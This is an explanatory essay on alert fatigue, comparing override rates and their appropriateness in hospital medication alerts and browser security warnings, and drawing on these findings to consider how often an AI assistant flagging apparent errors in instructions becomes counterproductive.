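# Alert fatigue and warning override rates as a lesson for AI error-flagging

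## What is alert fatigue, and what does an override rate measure?

Alert fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses to alerts among people who see many of them. An alert, or warning, is a message from a system that something may be wrong. Much of the research comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about doses, allergies and drug interactions, but researchers have also studied the problem in web browsers and in tools that check programmers' code. The figure they cite most often is the override rate, which is the share of alerts after which the user carries on with the original action. This rate is high in hospitals. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a range of 49 to 96 percent from earlier work. AI assistants now face a version of this problem because they come across apparent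 mistakes in the instructions and documents they read, and each time they tell someone about one (error-flagging, for short), that person has one more alert to deal with.

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an assistant to pay a supplier $48,000, but the attached invoice is for $4,800. The assistant can make the payment or point out the difference first. If the amount was a slip and the assistant pays it, the firm has to ask for $43,200 back. Asking takes the bookkeeper only half a minute, even if the amount was right, perhaps because the firm agreed to pay ten months ahead. For this one payment, asking is clearly better. But looking at a single payment leaves out the effect of repeated questions. Nearly the same reasoning favours asking about any oddity, and a bookkeeper who has answered forty needless questions this week may approve the forty-first without reading it.

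Developers do want their assistants to think past the literal instruction. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following". OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. That assistant misread a sound instruction, whereas the bookkeeper's instruction may itself be wrong, but OpenAI's advice fits both cases. The assistant should work out which actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects a model that carries out tasks on its own to fill in missing details without help, while controlling side effects in the real world. How much an assistant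 should ask depends on what people do when a machine keeps asking, and hospitals were collecting evidence on that long before AI assistants existed.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose the assistant checks 1,000 payments, 10 of which contain a real mistake. The base rate, the share of all checked cases that contain a mistake, is 1 percent. If the assistant flags 8 of the 10, its sensitivity, the share of real mistakes it catches, is 80 percent. It also raises 72 false alarms, flagging payments with nothing wrong. The bookkeeper therefore sees 80 alerts, of which 8 point to a real mistake, so the positive predictive value is 10 percent. She sees that nine in ten alerts were needless, but she never sees the 80 percent sensitivity.

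"False alarm rate" can refer to two metrics with different denominators. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) includes both among the metrics it collects from the hospital literature. Dividing the 72 false alarms by all 80 alerts gives 90 percent, while dividing them by the 990 payments that had nothing wrong gives about 7 percent. A vendor could truthfully quote the lower figure for a tool that its users find unbearable.

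Alerts also differ in how much they interrupt the user. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, distinguish active alerts from passive ones. Active alerts, also called interruptive alerts, are usually pop-ups that require a click or a stated reason before work can continue. Passive alerts, such as a coloured flag beside an abnormal value, can be left unread. A hard stop blocks the action, and the user can't dismiss it alone. These differences affect how annoying alerts are and how overrides are measured. Dismissing a pop-up leaves a record of the click, but a passive alert leaves no such record, so researchers have to infer the override from what the user did next.

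### Three processes under one name

People stop responding to alerts for at least three reasons, and writers on the subject call all of them "alert fatigue". Habituation is the weakening of a response through repetition. It can happen even if every alert is correct, as when a bookkeeper has seen the same box so often that she no longer takes in the words. The cry-wolf effect is learned distrust. She still reads the box, but she expects it to be wrong because earlier ones were. With overload, she has more alerts than she has time to examine, so some go unexamined whether or not she trusts them.

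Ancker and colleagues call alert fatigue a poorly defined concept and distinguish overload from desensitization, the decline in responsiveness that comes with repeated exposure. They treat uninformative alerts as part of the overload, and add that false alarms are known to make people less responsive. They argue that cutting uninformative alerts or lightening the work should help if overload is the cause, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look should help if the cause is desensitization. A new colour scheme will do little for someone who has correctly learned that the alerts are usually wrong. The remedy in that case is more accurate alerts, since discounting a source that errs nine times in ten is good reasoning.

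It is also unclear whether "alert fatigue" describes a feeling or a behaviour. The entry *Alert Fatigue, Health Personnel*, in the vocabulary that the National Library of Medicine uses to index medical papers, defines it as mental fatigue in health care providers who encounter numerous alerts. But staff can ignore alerts without feeling fatigued. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on the hospital's alerts because they were not effective, so the alerts did not cause fatigue. Patient safety and the $43,200 both depend on how staff respond to alerts, whether or not they feel tired.

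### The same override rate in two different hospitals

If the bookkeeper reads all 80 of her alerts and answers each one correctly, she fixes 8 payments and overrides 72 false alarms. Her override rate is 90 percent, even though she has made no errors.

A high override rate by itself is not evidence of inattention. To interpret it, we need to judge whether each alert was right and whether the person's response was right. These two judgments sort alerts into four groups. The figures below are invented and describe two hospitals that each show their doctors 100 alerts.

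| Of 100 alerts | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alert right, doctor acts on it | 9 | 9 |
| Alert right, doctor overrides it | 71 | 3 |
| Alert wrong, doctor overrides it | 19 | 87 |
| Alert wrong, doctor acts on it | 1 | 1 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 12% |
| Appropriate responses | 28% | 96% |

Hospital A has good alerts and doctors who ignore them. Hospital B has attentive doctors and poor software, and nearly all of its overrides are appropriate, meaning that expert reviewers would judge them correct. An administrator who sees only the 90 percent override rate cannot tell which of these situations her hospital is in. Auditing the ten accepted alerts would not help her either, because nine of them were right in both hospitals. The two hospitals also need different remedies. Switching off most of the alerts would be sensible in Hospital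 B but would remove warnings about 80 real problems in Hospital A. A campaign to make doctors heed alerts might save patients in Hospital A but would mostly push doctors in Hospital B into following bad advice.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent across studies.

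Park and colleagues sorted real alerts from a Seoul hospital's emergency department into the four groups. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse checked 382 passive medication alerts against patients' records and judged only 28 clinically appropriate. Physicians acted properly on 13 of these and wrongly overrode 15. Of the 354 inappropriate alerts, physicians rightly overrode 340 and responded wrongly to 8, and the reviewers could not decide about the other 6. The override rate was 92.9 percent, and 92.4 percent of responses were appropriate, which is very similar to Hospital B's figures.

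The sample probably looks more like Hospital B than the whole department did. The researchers drew their cases from 20 medication alerts that physicians often overrode, because they expected these to be less relevant, and they left out drug interactions. Agreement between reviewers on whether a response was appropriate was also only fair, with a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

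The 92.4 percent figure is weak evidence that physicians were paying attention. If overriding a wrong alert is always appropriate, a physician who dismissed all 382 alerts unread would have responded appropriately to the 354 wrong ones, or 92.7 percent. When most alerts are wrong, careful reading and blanket dismissal produce nearly the same score. The 28 correct alerts are a better test of attention, and physicians responded appropriately to fewer than half of them, though that proportion is rough because there were so few cases.

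### What counts as an override

Even the raw override rate depends on how long researchers track orders after an alert. In the Seoul sample, the computer log classed 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden. After the record review the number was 355, or 93 percent, because physicians had often withdrawn an order when the alert appeared and then issued it again. Park and colleagues counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. An earlier study by the same group, which used only the log, found a rate of 61.9 percent. The stricter counting rule explains part of the gap between the studies, though the researchers also mention their choice of alerts and a change in the system's drug database.

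What a prescriber does later can also make an override look less like neglect. Allison McCoy of Vanderbilt University and her colleagues evaluated 487 interruptive medication alerts for patients with acute kidney injury, and the trade outlet HealthExec reported the results in *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success*. Reviewers judged 80 percent of the alerts appropriate, and prescribers at first overrode 82 percent of them. Those two figures resemble Hospital A's, but the reviewers found only 17 percent of the responses inappropriate. Delay must be part of the explanation, because prescribers changed or stopped 228 of the drugs within 24 hours. They had initially overridden all but 87 of the alerts, so at least 141 of those changes followed an override. Many prescribers seem to have closed the pop-up and dealt with the drug later.

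Other researchers count responses differently. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, for instance, counts clinicians as not having responded whether they acknowledge, defer or dismiss an alert. Because definitions vary, two hospitals could report very different rates for similar behavior. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a narrative review, sensibly concludes that an override is an action and should not be treated as a synonym for fatigue or inattention. A user may override an alert because it is a duplicate, or because they know of an exception that the software does not cover.

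### How researchers have measured fatigue

People often blame alert fatigue for high override rates, but few systematic reviews define it. Ray and colleagues searched three medical databases up to 2024 for systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians and found 22 that reported at least one relevant measure. Only one, by Kane-Gill and colleagues in 2017, gave an operational definition of alert fatigue, meaning an explicit criterion for deciding whether it is present. Its criterion was the number of alerts, which measures clinicians' exposure but not their response.

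The team then widened its search to any measure connected with alerts. Twelve of the reviews reported how many alerts fired, and ten reported override rates. Three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate, which is what distinguishes Hospital A from Hospital B. A review of reviews can miss definitions in individual studies, and Ray and colleagues rated most of the 22 reviews as only medium in quality. Still, it seems unlikely that nearly all of these reviews would have missed a standard measure if one were in wide use.

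Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline and after controlling for other influences. The fall has to be sustained because a busy season can temporarily lower the rate even without fatigue. They describe the proposal as hypothetical and in need of testing.

They also suggest a rougher check, comparing override rates across kinds of alert. Fatigue is a plausible explanation if people override every kind at a similarly high rate, regardless of relevance. If the rates differ, people are still distinguishing between alerts, though perhaps badly. In one earlier study of outpatient prescribing, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Ray and colleagues think the clinicians may have underestimated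 these alerts. If so, stating the severity more clearly might work better than showing fewer alerts, which could let dangerous combinations through.

The recommended measure is clearly better than counting alerts or overrides, but someone has to judge each response, and reviewers do not agree very well. A hospital whose software has been noisy for ten years has no baseline from before its staff grew tired of the alerts, and staff who ignored the alerts from the first week will show no decline. The measure is also weakest where the alerts are poorest. If the doctors in Hospital B dismissed every alert without reading it, their rate of appropriate responses would fall only from 96 to 88 percent, while the number of right alerts they acted on would drop from nine out of twelve to none.

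## How often do clinicians override alerts, and how often are they right to?

Most hospital override figures come from the software doctors use to order drugs. A doctor chooses a drug and enters a dose, route and schedule. Before the order reaches the pharmacy, the software checks it against the patient's recorded allergies, current drugs, age and recent laboratory results, and against a drug database, which hospitals often buy from a commercial supplier. The database contains rules, such as maximum safe doses and pairs of drugs that interact badly, and usually grades each interaction by severity. If the order triggers a rule that the hospital has left switched on, an alert appears. The doctor can then change the order, cancel it or override the alert. Many systems require a reason for an override, which the doctor picks from a list or types in. A pharmacist who checks the order later may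 see a second set of alerts.

Alerts are common because the software has so many drug pairs to check. When a doctor adds an eleventh drug to a patient's ten, there are ten new pairs. In the Seoul hospital data that Park and colleagues audited, the system produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders over eleven months, about one for every ten orders. A simple interaction rule also applies to everyone who takes both drugs, including patients who have taken the pair safely for years and those whose doctors have already arranged blood tests.

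The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts can show what the rules leave out. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that the most common reasons were that the patient would be monitored and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Other reasons correct the software's information, for example that the allergy record is wrong, the medication list is out of date, or the patient is not pregnant. A doctor switching a patient from one drug to another will override a duplicate alert because the overlap is deliberate.

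The reason a doctor records for overriding an alert is weak evidence that the override was right. "Will monitor" takes one click to select and only states what the doctor plans to do later. O'Sullivan and colleagues found it among the most common reasons for overriding interaction alerts and concluded that such reasons gave little insight into alert fatigue. To find out whether an override was right, someone has to read the patient's chart and compare the decision with clinical guidelines. This is slow, so studies tend to count tens of thousands of overrides but review only hundreds of them for appropriateness.

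### What share of alerts do clinicians override?

Two recent meta-analyses give different average override rates for drug-interaction alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues included 44 studies, 25 of which reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts. They estimated an average override rate of 79.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 73.0 to 86.7. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), published in the *Health Informatics Journal*, pooled 16 studies and estimated 90 percent, with an interval of 85 to 95.

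Those intervals describe how uncertain the average is, and a particular hospital can fall well outside them. The individual rates that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected ran from 55.4 to 95.7 percent, so although "around 90 percent" is a fair description of many hospitals, it is a poor forecast for any one of them. With results so scattered, the average depends a good deal on which studies a team includes, which may be the only reason the two estimates differ. The lower estimate rests on a larger and more recent search but has not yet been peer reviewed.

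*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts* also covers other kinds of alert, and gives a range of 46.2 to 96.2 percent instead of a pooled figure. All 23 of its studies were observational: researchers recorded ordinary work and did not assign doctors to different systems. A difference between two hospitals could therefore come from their software, patients or staff.

Some of the variation comes from which alerts a hospital chooses to show. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had screened their interaction alerts to minimize unimportant ones. Over three years, the practices' doctors received 24,849 of these alerts and overrode 60 percent. That rate is near the bottom of the range for interaction alerts, and screening may be the reason, but the study had no unscreened group for comparison.

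Override rates also vary by department. In a study included in the 2020 review, Ahn and colleagues found that doctors overrode 94 percent of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57 percent on general wards. Emergency doctors may override more alerts because they are rushed, or because a doctor giving a single dose has less reason to worry about a combination that takes weeks to cause harm.

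Override rates can differ between doctors even within one department and for one kind of alert. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at renal alerts, which warn that a drug or dose is unsuitable for a patient with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2 percent of the 4,120 alerts over three years. Of the 584 prescribers, all but 40 saw 20 or fewer alerts, and this group overrode 70 percent on average. The other 40 triggered almost half of all the alerts and overrode 90.5 percent. They may have grown tired of seeing alerts so often. They may also have had more patients with long-standing kidney disease, whose doses they had already settled.

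Most of these figures come from computer logs, which can misclassify a response, as the Seoul audit found. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, avoided this problem by watching prescribers in person on three cardiology wards in an English hospital. The prescribers overrode 69 percent of 199 alerts. The sample is small, but it is some evidence that high override rates are not just a result of logging errors or American software.

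### When is the override correct?

Karen Nanji and her colleagues compared alert types in outpatient care between 2009 and 2011. Doctors placed 2,004,069 medication orders, which set off 157,483 alerts, and they overrode 82,889 (52.6 percent) of them. The team reviewed the charts for a sample of 600 overrides, using criteria it had agreed on for each alert type, and judged an average of 53 percent appropriate.

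The figures vary greatly by type of alert. The first two columns below come from the 2020 review's table of Nanji's results. The third is their product, an estimate of how many of every 100 alerts doctors wrongly overrode. A drug class is a family of related drugs, and a formulary alert suggests a product that the insurer or hospital prefers, usually because it is cheaper.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
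|---|---|---|---|
| Drug with drug class | 24.4% | 88% | 3 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Class with class | 69.7% | 69% | 22 |
| Formulary | 85.0% | 57% | 37 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug with drug | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were right to in 92% of the allergy cases and only 12% of the kidney cases. A manager who ranked alerts by override rate would treat the two alike, and would put formulary alerts at the top of the list even though ignoring one mostly costs money. The percentages by type are rough because the team reviewed 600 cases across eight alert types, but sampling error cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide.

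One likely explanation is that the alerts rely on information of differing quality. Allergy records contain mistakes and vaguely remembered childhood rashes, and the patient may have since taken the drug without trouble. A kidney alert is based on a blood test. In the study of kidney alerts, reviewers accepted overrides mostly because the test result had temporarily fallen below the drug's threshold.

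*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) found much the same ordering among hospital inpatients. Doctors at a 793-bed teaching hospital overrode 73.3 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts over three years, and about 60 percent of the overrides were appropriate. The appropriate share was 2.2 percent for kidney alerts and 26.4 percent for age-based alerts. The hospital used an older system it had built itself, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial software. The 2020 review lists an override rate of 46.2 percent for the same study, the lowest in its range, presumably because that figure covers more types of alert.

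Other research supports this for allergy alerts. PSNet (2019), the US government's patient-safety site, summarizes a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system. Clinicians overrode 81 percent of the warnings for inpatients and 77 percent for outpatients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96 percent of the overrides appropriate. Like the staff of Hospital B, these clinicians seem to have had poor alerts and mostly sound judgment.

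Estimates of how often clinicians are right to override interaction alerts differ widely. Nanji's outpatient study found 12 percent of overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* also covers outpatient care over the same three years and reports an almost identical override rate, but its reviewers judged 68.2 percent appropriate. They sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, a group one would expect to do worse, if anything. The difference probably comes from the criteria. If a doctor selects "will monitor", for instance, one team may accept the stated plan and another may look for proof that monitoring took place.

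Reviewers within a study usually agree well. In the 2020 review, kappa scores were between 0.79 and 0.97, compared with 0.28 for physicians' responses in the Seoul audit. But reviewers who apply the same written criteria should agree, so their agreement isn't evidence that the criteria are right. Another team using different criteria could be equally consistent and reach the opposite verdict.

The definition of an alert type can have a similar effect. Two studies led by Adrian Wong examined dose alerts in intensive care over nearly the same months, but one found 43.9 percent of overrides appropriate and the other 88.8 percent. The first left out drugs that doctors had ordered "as needed". The second looked only at alerts for exceeding a maximum dose, and the drug involved most often was insulin, according to PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support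 overrides*. Patients' insulin needs vary so much that a fixed maximum will often be wrong.

Intensive care is also an exception to the pattern for kidney alerts. In the first of Wong's two studies, clinicians overrode 97.1 percent of these alerts, and reviewers judged 87.5 percent of those overrides appropriate. A hospital has to review a sample of its own kidney alerts to find out whether they deserve more attention than they get, because the pattern in Nanji's table may not hold there.

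These results also complicate the rough test for fatigue that Ray and colleagues suggested, which is whether people override every kind of alert at a similarly high rate. Nanji's outpatient doctors showed no sign of fatigue by this test, with rates from 24 to 85 percent, yet they wrongly overrode most of their kidney alerts. In a study by Straichman and colleagues, also in the 2020 review, doctors overrode between 92 and 96 percent of every type of alert, including major interactions. That pattern suggests fatigue, but reviewers judged 84.5 percent of those overrides appropriate. As with the Seoul physicians, such figures don't show whether the doctors were reading the alerts.

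### Do wrong overrides harm patients?

The first of those intensive care studies, by Wong and his colleagues, also tracked harm among adults in six units at one institution from July 2016 to April 2017. The researchers examined 2,448 overridden alerts from 712 patient encounters and found 81.6 percent of the overrides appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events*. They also counted adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts* reports 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. In a regression model, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14, interval 4.63 to 7.71). The count includes potential as well as definite events, so it overstates the number of patients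 hurt.

The percentages imply that some 74 events followed about 450 inappropriate overrides, and some 55 followed about 2,000 appropriate ones. More than 40 percent of the events therefore came after a decision that the reviewers endorsed. An event can follow an appropriate override because a doctor may reasonably accept a risk when the alternatives are worse. If the inappropriate overrides had carried the same risk as the appropriate ones, about 12 events would still have followed them. Perfect responses could therefore have prevented at most around 62 events, or roughly half the total.

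The study was observational, so it is unclear how much of that half was preventable. Very sick patients take more drugs and may have both more hard-to-judge alerts and more complications from other causes. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with intensive care stays that were 2.25 days longer, but the link could run either way, because an adverse event prolongs a stay and a long stay leaves more time for errors. Reviewers may also judge a decision more harshly if they know it turned out badly.

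The size of the effect varied by alert type. Inappropriate overrides of kidney alerts were followed by 30.8 events per 100 overrides, and appropriate ones by none. The gap was much narrower for dose alerts, with 17.6 events per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 11.1 after appropriate ones. In Wong's separate study of maximum-dose alerts, both rates were lower, at 5.0 and 1.3 respectively.

In an earlier study, Wong's group found harm to be far rarer. They reviewed the records of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care and identified only seven adverse drug events, according to PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017). The later study followed patients as events unfolded, which probably revealed problems that nobody would have recorded as drug injuries, and it also counted potential events. Both studies found that harm was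 more likely after a wrong override, so that link is better established than how often harm occurs. The evidence is thin overall. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of their 44 studies measured clinical outcomes.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports 158 overrides that its reviewers judged inappropriate. Of these, 34 raised the patient's risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin, 26 raised the risk of heart damage, and another 45 raised the risk of very low blood pressure. The researchers did not count how many patients were injured.

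A high override rate doesn't show that a hospital would be better off without alerts. If doctors override 80 percent of alerts, they still respond to one in five, and some of those responses may prevent an injury. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that 58 reported better prescribing after a hospital or clinic introduced alerts. Randomized trials reported a benefit less often (8 of 13) than non-randomized studies (50 of 56). Interaction alerts, the type with the most research on overrides, improved prescribing in only five of ten studies, whereas dose-range checks did so in six of seven. Eleven studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most studies didn't meet the reviewers' quality criteria, and few before-and-after comparisons accounted for seasonal changes.

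### The San Francisco overdose

In 2013 a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed about 39 antibiotic pills when he should have taken one. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, interviewed those involved and wrote about it in his book *The Digital Doctor*. Writers on alert fatigue often cite the case.

The boy took one pill of the antibiotic Septra twice a day at home, and his doctor meant to continue this in hospital. But the ordering screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the doctor entered the 160 milligrams in one pill as if the screen were set to milligrams. The software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight in kilograms, which produced a dose of 38.5 pills, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015).

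In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter describes a doctor and then a pharmacist dismissing alerts about a 38-fold overdose. He attributes this to the number of alerts they received. In one month, UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts and its pharmacists received 160,000. The alerts also did little to distinguish an overdose of that size from a trivial discrepancy.

The two clinicians seem to have had different reasons for dismissing the alerts. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) reports that colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts". This is the distrust behind the cry-wolf effect, though the doctor could have learned it from colleagues before seeing many false alarms. The pharmacist's reason looks more like overload. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter describes four pharmacists sharing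 a room the size of a camper van, with alerts coming up on nearly every medication.

The order then went to a dispensing robot, which filled it. Wachter thinks that a technician counting pills out of a jar would have stopped halfway and asked what was going on. The nurse who received the pills was working on an unfamiliar floor, and she thought the dose looked strange. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016). Then she scanned the first pill. The barcode system checks that a nurse gives what the doctor ordered, so it confirmed the dose of 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was in some kind of research program, and gave him the pills. He took them all and hours later had a grand mal seizure, a convulsion of the whole body. He spent about an extra week in intensive care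 and survived.

The case proves that two trained people can dismiss a correct alert about an enormous error, but it is much weaker evidence that alert fatigue caused the injury. "It's never one thing, it's 10 things," Wachter told Perna (2015) in *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor*. After the pharmacist approved the order, every remaining safeguard failed without anyone overriding an alert. The nurse's problem was close to the opposite of alert fatigue, since she trusted a machine over her own sound doubt. A quieter pharmacy might have saved the boy, but so might a clearer dosing screen or a person counting the pills. A hospital can't determine from a single case which of these to fix first.

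The case also doesn't show how often such things happen. Wachter heard about the overdose at a meeting called to find its causes, and he chose to write about it because it seemed to him "the perfect case". He told Perna that he doubted he could have got permission if the boy had died. Hospitals don't hold such meetings when a doctor reads an overdose alert and corrects the dose, so those cases never become stories. To estimate the risk, we would need to know how many of UCSF's 190,000 monthly alerts were correct and how many of the correct ones staff heeded. Wachter's published interviews give neither number. According to PSNet's overview, few studies have quantified the harm from alert fatigue.

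A study that searched systematically for antibiotic overdoses is a better guide to frequency. Its researchers reviewed 55,546 orders, which according to PSNet were prescriptions with overridden alerts, and found that 539, about one in a hundred, were true overdoses. These overdoses got past the dismissed alerts and led to at least 1,965 excessive doses given to patients at that hospital. Loose stools and diarrhoea were more common among the patients who received them, but the documented harm was much milder than a seizure.

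## What made browser security warnings more effective?

Browser makers can count millions of responses to their warnings, and they can show a new warning to some users and see what changes. But they usually can't tell whether a user was right to dismiss a warning, whereas hospital researchers can check an override against the patient's chart.

Before a browser sends a password to a bank, it encrypts the connection and checks a certificate to confirm that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. The certificate is a digital document that identifies the site and carries the signature of an authority the browser trusts. If the certificate has expired, names a different site or comes from an unknown issuer, the browser stops and shows a certificate warning, also called an SSL warning after an older name for the encryption system. An attacker who intercepts the connection and poses as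 the bank will trigger this warning.

A site owner who forgets to renew a certificate will trigger a certificate warning, and so will a Wi-Fi network that redirects people to its log-in page. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases from an attack, so nobody can count the false alarms exactly. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites earlier research in which a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false warning because of a configuration mistake. False certificate warnings are much more common than false alarms about phishing (sites that imitate a trusted company to steal passwords) or malware (harmful software), because Chrome and Firefox detect those two dangers by checking addresses against a Google list of known bad sites, which is rarely wrong.

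### Laboratory studies

Early laboratory studies made certificate warnings look almost useless. In a 2006 experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a Firefox warning without reading it, and only one could later describe its contents. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information on their bank's website and a university library's. On the bank's site, 90 percent of Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 users continued past the warning, compared with 55 percent of Firefox 3 users, who saw a more elaborate one. On the library's site, the figures were 95 percent for Firefox 2, 100 percent for Internet Explorer 7 and 60 percent for Firefox 3. The Firefox 3 warning may have worked partly because it was confusing. *Improving SSL Warnings*, a 2015 Google paper by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, reports that some participants found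 it so complicated that they asked to switch browsers.

The laboratory seems to have made people less careful. When another team repeated Sunshine's experiment, more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study of a banking task, 53 percent of the 57 participants clicked through the warning, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords did.

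Active phishing warnings did better. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) told participants that they were in a study of online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards. The experimenter then sent them fake emails about the orders, with links to imitation log-in pages. Nine of the ten people whose browsers gave no warning entered their details. So did nine of the ten who had a passive warning in Internet Explorer, which some people dismissed by accident because they were typing when it appeared. Active warnings protected nearly four in five of those who saw them. None of the 20 people with Firefox's active warning entered their details, but 9 of the 20 with Internet Explorer's did.

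Internet Explorer's active warning was probably less effective because it looked like the browser's certificate warning. Half of the people who saw it thought they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. Several said they always ignored such messages or that earlier ones had been false. The groups were small and participants had chosen their own browsers, so other differences could have contributed. Still, these comments suggest that false certificate alarms had reduced users' trust in a much more accurate warning.

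### What people did with 25 million real warnings

Akhawe and Felt avoided the artificiality of the laboratory by using data that browsers send to their makers from users who agree to share it. In spring and summer 2013 they recorded 25,405,944 warnings that users could bypass in Chrome and Firefox. The table gives the clickthrough rate, which is what browser researchers call the override rate.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
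|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings. This is strong evidence against the view, common among security researchers at the time, that users ignore every warning. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable of the six because it is based on only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing early versions of the browser. The other figures come from ordinary releases and far larger samples.

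In both browsers, people heeded the accurate warnings more than the inaccurate ones. They may have learned which alerts to trust, though the warnings also differed in appearance and in the danger they described. Chrome's malware warning provides a further hint, because its clickthrough rate moved between 11.2 and 24.9 percent from week to week, while Firefox's hardly changed. If a well-known site accidentally carried an advertisement from a malicious source, Chrome replaced the entire page with a warning, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that people who trusted the site didn't believe the warning. Firefox blocked only the advertisement and showed the rest of the page, so its users didn't have to decide whether to continue.

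Chrome users clicked through 81.8 percent of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer, 62.8 percent of those about a mismatched name and 57.4 percent of those about an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt take this variation as a sign that some users were paying attention. They reject another explanation, that untrusted issuers are more common on unimportant sites, because Firefox users confirmed exceptions at similar rates for every kind of error. But Firefox recorded the kind of error only after someone had clicked two buttons to get past the warning, and by then most people had probably made up their minds. The Firefox data therefore can't rule out that explanation.

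The timing data are similarly ambiguous. Of the people who clicked through, 47 percent did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. People also dismissed the most common error, an untrusted issuer, faster than the others. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with fatigue, but people would also click quickly if they were returning to a familiar site whose certificate had never been valid and had already decided it was safe.

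### Why did Chrome users click through twice as often?

Chrome's certificate warning had a clickthrough rate 37 points above Firefox's. Getting past the warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks explained much of the gap. Chrome users bypassed malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though this took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. About 85 percent of Firefox users who reached the last step of the certificate warning completed it. People seem to decide once and then click as many times as they need to. Felt and colleagues later gave effort a somewhat larger role, reporting that an extra step raises the share of people who turn back by 2 to 15 percent, depending on how complex it is.

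Some of the gap came from which warnings the researchers counted. Chrome didn't let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal and Twitter, and the researchers left those warnings out. Firefox had few such rules, so its figures included more warnings on sites where people are likely to be careful. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points, if no Chrome user would have clicked through the warnings on those sites.

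Firefox also saved a user's decision by default, whereas Chrome showed the same warning at every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a bad certificate but visits another such site nine times. Firefox records one warning heeded and one bypassed, a clickthrough rate of 50 percent. For the same behaviour, Chrome records one heeded and nine bypassed, a rate of 90 percent. People may also have learned to dismiss Chrome's repeated warnings without reading them, but the study didn't measure how often people returned to the same sites.

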